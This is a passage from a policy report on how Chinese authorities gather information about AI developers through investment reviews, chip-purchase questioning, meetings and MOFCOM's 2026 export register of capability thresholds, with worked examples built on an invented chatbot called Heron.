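| General review | 30 working days | Approve, or start a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, or longer in special circumstances | Approve, approve with conditions, or prohibit |

A deal that went through all three stages would take at least five months if the office used all the time it is allowed. Time the parties spend preparing extra documents doesn't count toward the limit, and they are not allowed to complete the deal in the meantime.

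Article 10 could give officials the most information about an AI company. It lets the office request further documents and question the parties, who must cooperate. Officials could ask how Heron's engineers trained the current model (level 2) or how well the next one performs in tests (level 3). If they approved the deal with conditions, they could also inspect the company's premises to check that it was complying.

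The standard documents describe the buyer and the deal in more detail than the technology. A developer that takes no foreign investment has nothing to declare, however advanced its research is.

### Undoing a finished deal

Neither Meta nor Manus declared the purchase, according to Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center. In such cases the office can order the parties to declare the deal. If they refuse, or if the office prohibits a deal they have already completed, they must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation before the deal. The decision is final and cannot be appealed in court.

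O'Melveny calls the Manus order the first under these rules to undo a completed deal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, says in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that this was also the first time the NDRC had publicly used the review to block a foreign investment in Chinese AI.

Lawyers and analysts have debated whether the rules applied. The rules cover direct and indirect investment in China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* therefore treated jurisdiction as an open question. The lawyer writing for Chambers points out that the order refers to the Manus "project", not a company. In his reading, officials treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as parts of one Chinese business. This is plausible, but the order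 does not explain its legal basis.

The review rules set no fines. Companies that ignore them get a bad record in the state's credit system and face penalties under other regulations. Officials had better ways to apply pressure in this case. Two founders were reportedly unable to leave China, and Meta earned $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, even though its platforms are blocked there.

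### Cybersecurity review is something else

The CAC runs a cybersecurity review that is separate from the security review of foreign investment. Its current rules, the *网络安全审查办法* (2021), took effect in February 2022. They apply when operators of critical infrastructure buy network products or services, or when an online platform handles data in a way that may affect national security. The CAC checks whether a product or a set of data is safe, even if the owner is entirely Chinese. Thirteen bodies issued the rules, including the NDRC and the ministries responsible for the police and state security.

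The best-known case, under an earlier version of the rules, involved the ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC opened a review in July 2021, two days after Didi's shares started trading in New York. A year later it fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for violating data laws. The CAC reported, among other findings, that Didi had collected 107 million records of passengers' faces without needing them.

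Investigators must have looked closely at Didi's data to count those records. A similar investigation of an AI developer could reveal a lot about the data it holds, which is level 2 knowledge, without testing its models.

### Did officials know before the announcement?

Officials knew about the company well before Meta bought it. In March 2025, the Beijing municipal government announced that Monica, an earlier assistant from the same team, had completed the registration required for generative AI services, according to Reuters. The company's move to Singapore was public by July, five months before the sale, so any official who followed the news could have known that one of China's most celebrated AI companies had left. There is no public sign that anyone tried to bring it back.

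No published evidence shows that officials knew about the sale before 29 December. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, agrees with Zhu that Manus had not declared the sale. Both were defending the order and had an interest in presenting the companies as evasive. Meta's statement that it had obeyed the law is consistent with their account, since Meta could have believed it had nothing to declare.

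The timing also suggests that the sale surprised officials. If they had heard about the talks, they could have called in the founders before the deal closed, which would have been much easier than undoing it afterwards. Instead they took almost four months to reach a decision, and Manus took more than three further months to announce its separation. Someone in a local office may have known about the talks and seen no reason to object, but if so, the information led to no visible action.

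Officials seem to have acted sooner in later cases. By May 2026 they had ordered another AI company, MiroMind, not to relocate, and had given similar warnings to Moonshot and StepFun while the two were considering stock market listings. The congressional commission's bulletin does not explain how officials learned of these companies' plans. They may have used informal contacts or read the widespread press speculation about listings.

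### What the review taught them about the technology

The review office published no findings about Manus's technology. Yuyuan Tantian cited experts who said that regulators would assess risks concerning technology, talent and data. To assess these properly, officials would have to find out who wrote the software, where they wrote it and whose data they used. This is level 2 knowledge, and much of it concerns the company's past.

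Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, thinks that Manus's algorithms, system architecture and methods of combining several models raised concerns about technology exports. *The Meta-Manus deal* is his analysis of the case, not an account of what officials examined. The only questions the press has reported were put to the founders in March and were about investment rules.

The officials may have asked much more. The lawyer writing for Chambers believes a prohibition usually comes after the company has explained itself and the two sides have failed to agree. If that happened here, Manus may have had to describe its software in detail to people who could have passed it on to technical experts. But the order does not show whether such talks took place.

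Officials would have learned little about the most advanced Chinese models from even a complete description of Manus, because the company did not train any. They also would not have learned how much research AI agents were doing at DeepSeek or Alibaba, which is level 4 knowledge.

The review may have given officials a way to learn about an American developer. The congressional commission suggests that Manus's core team could have picked up valuable technical knowledge from Meta while the two companies were combining their work. The engineers would still remember any such knowledge after Meta deleted files and revoked passwords. Chinese officials could question the founders about it, though there are no reports that they have.

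### The outbound investment rules

The security review of foreign investment starts when there is a foreign buyer, so officials relying on it could easily miss Manus's move to Singapore. A 34-article State Council regulation on Chinese investment abroad, described in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026 and may help them notice such a move earlier.

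The regulation applies to more than money. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026), limits on technology exports now explicitly cover transfers made by sending technical staff abroad or arranging cross-border training. Officials may also review deals and restructurings entirely outside China, wherever the companies are registered. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, adds that a founder's presence in China may be enough to bring a company under the rules, even if the founder does not live there permanently.

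Article 15 sets up a security review for outbound investment, and companies and individuals must cooperate with it. Haynes Boone's *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that the NDRC and MOFCOM lead this review too. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the penalties are heavier than those under the foreign investment review and include fines, forced sales and restrictions on future investment abroad.

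Under these rules, Manus might have had to seek permission before moving its 40 core staff to Singapore, if their knowledge included technology subject to export limits. Officials would then have heard about the move from the company five months before Meta's announcement, and would have had a reason to ask what each engineer worked on. Since October, companies have also had to register some technology transfers with MOFCOM, including those in which control passes to a foreign owner.

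The regulation leaves important details to later rules. When Mayer Brown analysed it in June, the State Council had not yet specified which investments would need a security review, how the procedure would work or what thresholds would apply. Until it does, a founder who wants to open a small research office in Singapore may not know whether they have to report it.

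## Chip purchases and closed meetings with developers

Every developer needs chips, whether or not it has foreign investors. Since mid-2025, Chinese officials have repeatedly questioned companies about buying American chips. In the summer of 2026, they also called in developers to discuss limits on the companies' most advanced models, including some not yet released.

### From chips to a training run

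The number and type of a company's chips limit how much computation it can put into training a model. In the summer of 2026 ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. An H200 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the number format commonly used for training, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. If ByteDance used all 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total would be:

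10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ calculations

This is about three times the threshold above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks. An official who knows the chip count can make the same calculation. The result is an upper limit on the training compute from those chips, because the company may use many of them to serve customers instead. ByteDance also has many other chips, and it bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis.

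### "Why not buy Chinese chips?"

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit documents, Fortune (2025) reported. Officials feared that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely.

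The CAC and other agencies also met with Nvidia's customers, including Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller companies. They asked why the companies needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy from Chinese suppliers, according to *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle based on unnamed sources. MIIT asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance the same question, according to Wu and Olcott's (2025) Financial Times article, *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*.

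Nvidia had asked its Chinese customers for materials to submit to a US government review. One source told Reuters that officials also feared these materials could include client data.

News organisations disagree about what officials told the companies to do. Reuters' sources said nobody had ordered the companies to stop buying. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes notices that discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. The Information reported that the CAC had met more than a dozen companies and ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases altogether. All three accounts may be accurate if different agencies gave different instructions. Reporters who cannot establish whether the companies received an order are unlikely to find out how the companies replied.

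The CAC was blunter in September, when it told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

Officials may have questioned the companies partly to put pressure on them. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, thought Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to create enough demand for Huawei's chips while still letting companies buy the H20s they needed. Officials trying to sell more Huawei chips may not pay much attention to a company's training plans.

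### How many, and what for?

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. In early January Chinese officials asked some companies to halt their orders, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. Later that month they approved large purchases but had not yet settled the conditions. One source said the licences were too restrictive for companies to place orders (The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*). DeepSeek received a similar approval, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*.

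In July officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. To get approval, a company had to say how many chips it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By August the NDRC was deciding on server orders case by case.

| Date | H200 chips | What the reported figure covers |
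|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than 400,000 | Conditional approvals for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 | The total that officials were considering for all companies |
| August 2026 | About 20,000 | First deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent |

A company's reason for wanting chips could be more useful to officials than the number it wants. If a company says it needs 50,000 chips to train a new model from October, officials know the approximate size and date of the training run before it starts, whereas the CAC usually sees a model only when the company is ready to launch it. This is level 2 knowledge, and it gives officials some idea of how capable the model might be.

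The answers may not be honest, though. The total under discussion in July was less than half of what companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). A company that expects to get half of what it requests has good reason to request twice what it needs. To detect this, officials would have to compare the request with the company's existing chips and data centres.

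In September MIIT reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others about their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, which is meant for professional computers. Reuters could not verify the report, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). If it is correct, ByteDance has had to account for its chip purchases to three agencies, the CAC, MIIT and the NDRC, in little more than a year. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the agencies compare its answers.

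Officials may already be learning much less from the H200 applications. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was "no longer shipping" the chip to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Companies that use Chinese chips instead, as Meituan did for LongCat 2.0, have no foreign purchase to justify. Alibaba designs its own chips, including the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive calls the most powerful AI chip in China. Officials could ask Chinese chipmakers for their sales figures, but they would need figures from all of them to know what chips one developer has.

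### Data centres in China

In the autumn of 2025 the government told new data centres that had received state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on the others case by case, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025).

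To apply this rule, regulators needed to know how far each project had got and which chips it had installed or ordered. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the authorities could in principle compile a fairly full inventory. However, the sources did not say which regulators had issued the order and did not know whether it applied nationwide.

Such an inventory would show where the chips are but not necessarily who uses them. A data centre may rent its servers to ten companies, and only the owner and those companies know which of them is training a large model. The inventory could also miss chips that companies bought on the grey market, where Nvidia's H200 and B200 were widely available in late 2025 even though American rules banned their export to China.

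Beijing has told companies to keep most of their approved H200s in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers on the mainland use them remotely. Hiding a large cluster there would be difficult, because each chip draws about 700 watts and the city's data centres have a capacity of only about 581 megawatts. If companies installed 200,000 there, the chips alone would need 140 megawatts, almost a quarter of that capacity.

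### Chips abroad

Chinese officials probably know least about the chips that developers rent in other countries. The Financial Times found that in late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, in data centres that non-Chinese companies own and run (Reuters (2025)). No chips enter China under such a lease, so the NDRC has no import to approve. Officials could trace large payments abroad or ask the developer, but they cannot easily send an inspector to count servers in Malaysia.

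Some developers rely heavily on these rented chips. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

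That estimate came before the US Commerce Department restricted such access in November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the new rule also requires data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. The US government may therefore learn more than the Chinese government about this part of Chinese developers' computing power.

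American officials had already investigated one supplier, Megaspeed. The Singapore company provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and inspected the company together with Singapore police in June.

The American rule could also help the Chinese state keep track of its developers. If they can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad, they will have to do more of their training at home, where officials can more easily find out about it.

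### The talks of June and July 2026

On 7 July 2026 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that Chinese authorities had spent the past month meeting leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. MOFCOM led the talks, and the companies present included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). The NDRC also took part. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

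The talks continued after the Reuters report. Later in July the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was consulting companies about stopping foreign users from downloading the weights of the most advanced models, while still letting them use those models online. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) explains that officials were also considering limits on sending training data abroad and on using foreign manufacturers to make advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. MOFCOM opened its export register three months later.

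The talks covered models that the companies had not yet released, which could have given officials knowledge at level 3. Officials would find it hard to decide which future models to keep in China without some idea of what those models will be able to do. Trivium China's analysts thought Beijing wanted to work with developers to control access to dangerous models, much as the US government does with American developers. Officials would need to know about a model's abilities before its release to do that.

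But the companies could have discussed unreleased models in general terms, without giving test results or even naming them. They also had a reason to play down their models' abilities, since the most capable ones would face the tightest limits. Industry participants reportedly warned officials that strict controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad. None of these accounts mentions officials testing an unreleased model or asking for a demonstration.

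### What officials can learn from a meeting

Chinese officials can call in almost any technology company and ask it almost anything, without publishing a rule first. The company needs their goodwill for its next chip order or filing, so it can hardly refuse. Officials can also arrange meetings quickly. The CAC met more than a dozen companies within weeks of the American decision on the H20 chip.

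A well-chosen question can bring out information that no form covers. In November 2026, people familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that its unreleased GLM-5.5 would have roughly 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and was behind schedule. One of them said the delay was partly because American developers had become better at stopping distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. Since a reporter could learn this without any legal powers, an official who can hold up Zhipu's chip orders should be able to learn more, as long as they think to ask.

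Officials sometimes call a meeting mainly to deliver a message. Chen's *For Nvidia* cites sources close to the CAC who said the agency wanted to use its July 2025 meeting to warn Nvidia and other American chip companies. The CAC announced that meeting on its website, but outsiders know about the meetings with Chinese developers only from leaks, which mostly concern what officials asked or wanted. There is no public record of what the companies answered, whether anyone wrote the answers down, or which other agencies received them.

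The officials themselves may not know whether an answer is true. They can compare a claim about imported chips with customs records, but claims about research are much harder to check. Suppose an official asks the founder of the start-up behind Heron, the invented chatbot, how much of the company's research is now done by AI agents, and the founder says "about a quarter". That could mean a quarter of the code, the experiments or the working hours. To find out which, the official would need the company's internal records and someone able to interpret them. A rival that says "half" at the next meeting may be counting something else.

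## The export register of October 2026

Three months after its talks with developers, MOFCOM put some questions to them in writing through Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, which it issued jointly with the science ministry. The announcement requires companies to register certain technologies before exporting them.

The announcement also contains a draft list of technologies that China intends to ban or restrict from export. The list was open for comment and did not yet restrict any exports, but the ministries immediately used it to define what companies must register. A developer might therefore have to report a sale that it was still free to make.

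### The draft list

The list would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that the two ministries have revised several times since 2001. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The ministries want to ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. Companies can apply for licences to export restricted technologies, but not banned ones.

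Comments closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have adopted a final list. They may take a while, since an earlier revision of the same catalogue, described in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, went out for comment on 2 January 2025 and became final only that July. The duty to register lasts until the new list takes effect.

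MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it does not target any country. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's concern that China could lose control of technologies or see them spread improperly. One example is AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it, which an attacker could use against power grids or government systems.

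### Three tests for a large model

The core technology of a large model is on the restricted list if the model meets any one of three tests, as 荣 explains:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Suppose the start-up behind Heron, the invented chatbot, trains a successor with 2 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text. Like most large Chinese models, Heron 2 is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 50 billion. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The total is:

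6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is only 12 per cent of the compute threshold, and the company would need more than 330 trillion tokens to reach it. But Heron 2 is on the list because the size test counts all the parameters, including those inactive for any given token.

| Invented model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Test it meets |
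|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Size |
| A model that always uses all its parameters | 450 billion | 450 billion | 40 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Compute |
| A small, efficient model | 300 billion | 20 billion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Neither, unless it ranks in the top ten |

The compute threshold is high for companies that are short of chips. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in the summer could train Heron 2 in about five weeks, but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ operations. The formula leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Such training can add a lot of computation, and neither 荣 nor the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian says whether it counts.

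荣 counts three current models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 would join them if it has the roughly 3 trillion that Reuters' sources described. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it qualifies on ability because 荣 ranks it in the world's top ten.

The ranking test is the most interesting of the three for a government trying to follow AI progress, because an efficiently trained model can stay below the compute threshold and still rank in the top ten. It is also the hardest to apply. Published accounts of the draft do not name a leaderboard or a date for the comparison, and public leaderboards do not rank unreleased models. A developer would have to compare its own test results with its competitors' to judge whether its model ranked in the top ten.

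### Agents, data and chips

The draft has separate tests for AI agents. 荣 lists three abilities, any one of which is enough to put an agent's technology on the restricted list:

| Ability | Minimum | How well the agent must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of 20 or more steps | Divides the task correctly at least 80 per cent of the time and completes at least 90 per cent of the steps |
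| Teamwork | Runs 60 or more agents at once | Takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, with results at least 85 per cent consistent |
| Use of tools | Works with 200 or more outside tools | Chooses the right tool, and combines three or more successfully, at least 90 per cent of the time |

These tests measure performance, which the CAC's filing standard hardly covers. 荣 expects them to affect agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Another set of tests covers agents that make fast decisions in complex situations and beat 90 per cent of people at standard games. Tencent and NetEase have such systems for video games. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but could not freely transfer the decision-making software.

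An agent that passes the tests would move from the restricted list to the banned one if its main purpose is to serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The ministries would also ban exports of models of any size trained on "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", two categories that Chinese law reserves for data affecting national security.

A general-purpose model that is good at hacking is harder to classify. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, but the best programming models can do both. If officials treated such a model as malware technology, its developer could not legally release the weights worldwide. A company that suspected this would have reason to say little about the model's hacking ability on the form.

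The hardware items include designs for AI chips made with processes of 14 nanometres or finer, but not finished chips. They also include the technology for connecting and running clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators. A developer that designs its own chips, as Alibaba does, may have to tell MOFCOM before it sends a design to a foreign manufacturer, which would give officials some idea of its future computing power.

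Work on the draft started in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian, and officials consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, said officials kept adjusting some of the AI items to keep up with the industry. To choose numbers such as 60 agents, rather than 20 or 200, the drafters presumably needed some idea of what the best systems could do. They may have learned more about the state of the art from drafting the list than they will from the register.

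### Filling in the form

Since 16 October, companies have had to register an export of any listed technology on MOFCOM's website beforehand. This includes exports they had already started but not completed. Four situations trigger the duty:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
3. The owner of the technology, or whoever controls that owner, changes to a foreign party, as happened when Meta bought Manus.
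4. MOFCOM tells the company to register for some other reason.

MOFCOM can use the last of these to widen the register by issuing a notice. For example, it might not need a new regulation to require developers to report every model with more than 2 trillion parameters that they offer to foreigners in any form.

MOFCOM's spokesperson said on the day of the announcement that companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. They can consult either ministry if they have trouble. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies now mostly want to know whether clearer practical guidance will follow.

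Suppose an Indonesian bank wants to run Heron 2 on its own servers. The start-up knows the model has 2 trillion parameters, so it registers the licence before handing over the weights.

| Information required | The start-up's answer |
|---|---|
| Exporter | The start-up and its details |
| Recipient | The bank and its details |
| Destination | Indonesia |
| Technology and its use | A large language model, for customer service |
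| Expected value | 30 million yuan |

An official who reads this learns that the start-up has a model that meets at least one of the three tests. The announcement does not mention test results, training compute or chips. It describes these five items as the main ones, but the form in its second annex and the online system set the exact requirements, so companies may have to provide more. How much officials learn depends largely on the detail they expect under "technology". If they accept "a large language model", they will not know which test the model met.

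The company must normally make a separate entry for each export, though it can combine several technologies that go to the same recipient at the same time. Over a few months, the entries would show which countries want Chinese AI, what for and at what price. MOFCOM says the register is meant to help it learn about demand for technology exports, manage them more "scientifically" and guard against risks. The entries would also help the ministry judge how much business companies would lose from a restriction before making it final. MOFCOM does not list following the progress of research among its aims.

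The announcement does not require the start-up to wait for an answer. It sets no approval step, minimum notice period or penalty of its own, although the ministries cite the foreign trade law as its basis. Its formal requirements are much lighter than those of the CAC's filing, under which a company cannot launch a chatbot until officials have tested it.

### Apps, open weights and automatic licences

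Most foreigners who use a Chinese model reach it through an app or an API, and the model stays on the developer's servers. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the decisive question was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. On that basis the ministry excludes apps, websites, APIs, online software services and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported that the proposals covered the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through APIs.

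Technology already made public through open release or academic papers is also exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore exempt despite its ranking, as are the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so this exemption does not cover it, but Baidu has nothing to register if it offers the model only through an API.

The rules cover new open releases, but Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that these would qualify for an automatic licence. The developer would still have to report the release, but officials would not assess each case. MOFCOM describes this as *ji bao ji chu*, roughly "report it and it can go".

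| How Heron 2 reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft list |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API | Outside the rules |
| As weights that anyone can download | Automatic licence |
| On the start-up's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

Automatic licences would also be available to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there or carry out joint research with foreign resources. Companies would have to report some activities that officials now have trouble seeing. But Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres that other companies own and run, so this provision does not obviously apply to them. Any further guidance would need to clarify whether they would have to report sending their training software to a rented server in Malaysia.

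Under "report it and it can go", the state could get very little warning of an open release, because a developer could fill in the form and post the weights the same day. The form is also poorly suited to open releases, which have no particular recipient or destination and may have an expected value of zero.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, an affiliate of the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the registration formalities and had then carried out open releases and licensing for use abroad.

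The Chinese wording describes two companies that registered and then went ahead, and does not mention any approval. The meaning changed somewhat in English. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) says the companies won "state approval". Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, translates the sentence to mean that they obtained the rights to release and license their models.

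An official may still have looked at the entries and told the companies there was no objection. Chinese regulators have turned a filing into something close to a licence before, and DeepSeek would be unlikely to publish weights if MOFCOM had asked it to wait. Both cases went smoothly, so they do not show what happens when officials are unhappy.

If the post is accurate, the register was in use within a week. By contrast, there is still no public sign that any developer has registered a project under the ethics measures. The post would also suggest that developers treat an open release as an export, which the four triggers do not make explicit. That reading is reasonable, because a company that lets anyone use its weights is in effect licensing them to foreigners.

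The post does not name the models or make clear which company released weights and which licensed them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already public and therefore exempt, so DeepSeek either registered something newer or registered when it did not have to. The companies' answers on the form are also unknown, and neither company replied to reporters' requests for comment. Yuyuan Tantian had reason to cite two well-known companies that had registered without trouble, because it was defending the policy against the charge that China was blocking AI exports.

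### How far the register reaches

Announcement No. 48 is arguably China's first capability-based reporting rule for AI models. The CAC's filing depends on whether a service is open to the public, and the ethics list depends on what a system is for, so weak and highly capable chatbots go through the same procedures. The announcement requires developers to report only the highly capable ones, and its tests for agents are stricter about performance than any other rule Chinese developers must follow. The entries also go directly to a central ministry, without passing through a provincial office or the company's own committee.

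The rule also covers the models that matter most at present, because several of China's leading developers publish their weights. Each new model that meets a test should have an entry in the register before its release. This could give MOFCOM a short list of the country's strongest models. The CAC has no obvious equivalent among its more than a thousand filed services. Officials can also check part of the list, because anyone can count a model's parameters once its weights are public. They would soon discover if a developer had claimed 1.9 trillion parameters for a model with 2.1 trillion.

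But a model's ability matters for registration only if the company exports the model. Suppose the start-up trains a Heron 3 with 5 trillion parameters, sells access to Chinese customers and offers an API to everyone else. It would have nothing to register, however capable the model was. Nor would it have to register the agent that designs and runs its experiments. That agent might plan 30 steps ahead and coordinate 80 copies of itself, which is well within the restricted range, but the company doesn't have to tell MOFCOM about it as long as it stays on the company's own servers in Hangzhou.

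The questions on the form are also the ones a trade ministry would ask. The buyer, country and price are useful for export policy, but they reveal little about how a model was built and nothing about how soon the next one will come. The register is therefore better described as a trade record limited to advanced technology. It can give officials a little level 3 knowledge, such as that an unreleased model is large or highly ranked, perhaps a few hours before everyone else finds out.

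The register could become more useful once the list is final. The start-up would then need a decision from officials before it could license Heron 2 to the Indonesian bank, and they could withhold that decision until they understood what the model could do. This would give them the kind of leverage the CAC has over public chatbots, but only over companies that want to transfer their technology to foreigners.

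Developers may want to release model weights less often. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy puts its strictest conditions on releasing the weights of models at or above the frontier. If DeepSeek decides that such a model is too dangerous to publish and offers it only through an API, it will have no export to register. MOFCOM would then receive entries for DeepSeek's safer models that met a test, but not for its most dangerous one.

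## What Beijing knew about DeepSeek, and how information gets lost on the way up

DeepSeek released its R1 model around noon on 20 January 2025. That afternoon, according to Geopolitechs, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, giving Premier Li Qiang his opinion of the government's draft annual report. The Carnegie Endowment believes R1 surprised China's leaders. If so, the surprise came in the same week that Li met Liang.

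### The trail before R1

DeepSeek left plenty of traces before 2025. Some involved a state body, and others were there for any official who looked.

| Date | Event | State body involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A company of High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, becomes a national "high-tech enterprise" | Science ministry |
| 2021 | High-Flyer buys 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips | None known |
| May 2023 | High-Flyer announces DeepSeek | None known |
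| 2023 | DeepSeek's Beijing company helps draft a data security standard | National standards body |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 starts a price war among Chinese developers | None known |
| Late 2024 | DeepSeek shows an early version of R1 | None known |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek signs a set of safety commitments | A think tank under MIIT |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes its paper on V3 | None known |
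| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Liang meets the premier | State Council |

DeepSeek was open about its ambitions. When the company was founded, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reported that it wanted to build real human-level AI. The V3 paper reported that training cost under $6 million and used just over 2,000 chips, which is level 2 knowledge, available to anyone who read the paper. The early version of R1 was briefly the world's best model at mathematics, according to The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024).

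The official contacts are less impressive when examined individually. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* treats the "high-tech enterprise" title as an early sign of recognition, but notes that 8,463 companies in Zhejiang received it in 2020. DeepSeek was one of thirty main drafters of the data security standard, which concerned automated decisions based on personal information and had little to do with training large models.

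The safety commitments are better evidence. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes how DeepSeek and sixteen other companies promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models could do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, announced the commitments, so people close to a ministry had DeepSeek on a list of seventeen developers a month before R1. There is no sign that DeepSeek had sent them any test results.

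The CAC probably knew the company too. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the services that had completed filing by the end of March 2025, and DeepSeek had run a public chatbot before R1, so officials may well have tested an earlier model. But DeepSeek would not have stood out in the CAC's records. In April 2025 they contained 3,739 generative tools, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Alibaba had registered 66 of them, the games company NetEase 37 and DeepSeek three.

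### Hangzhou and Zhejiang

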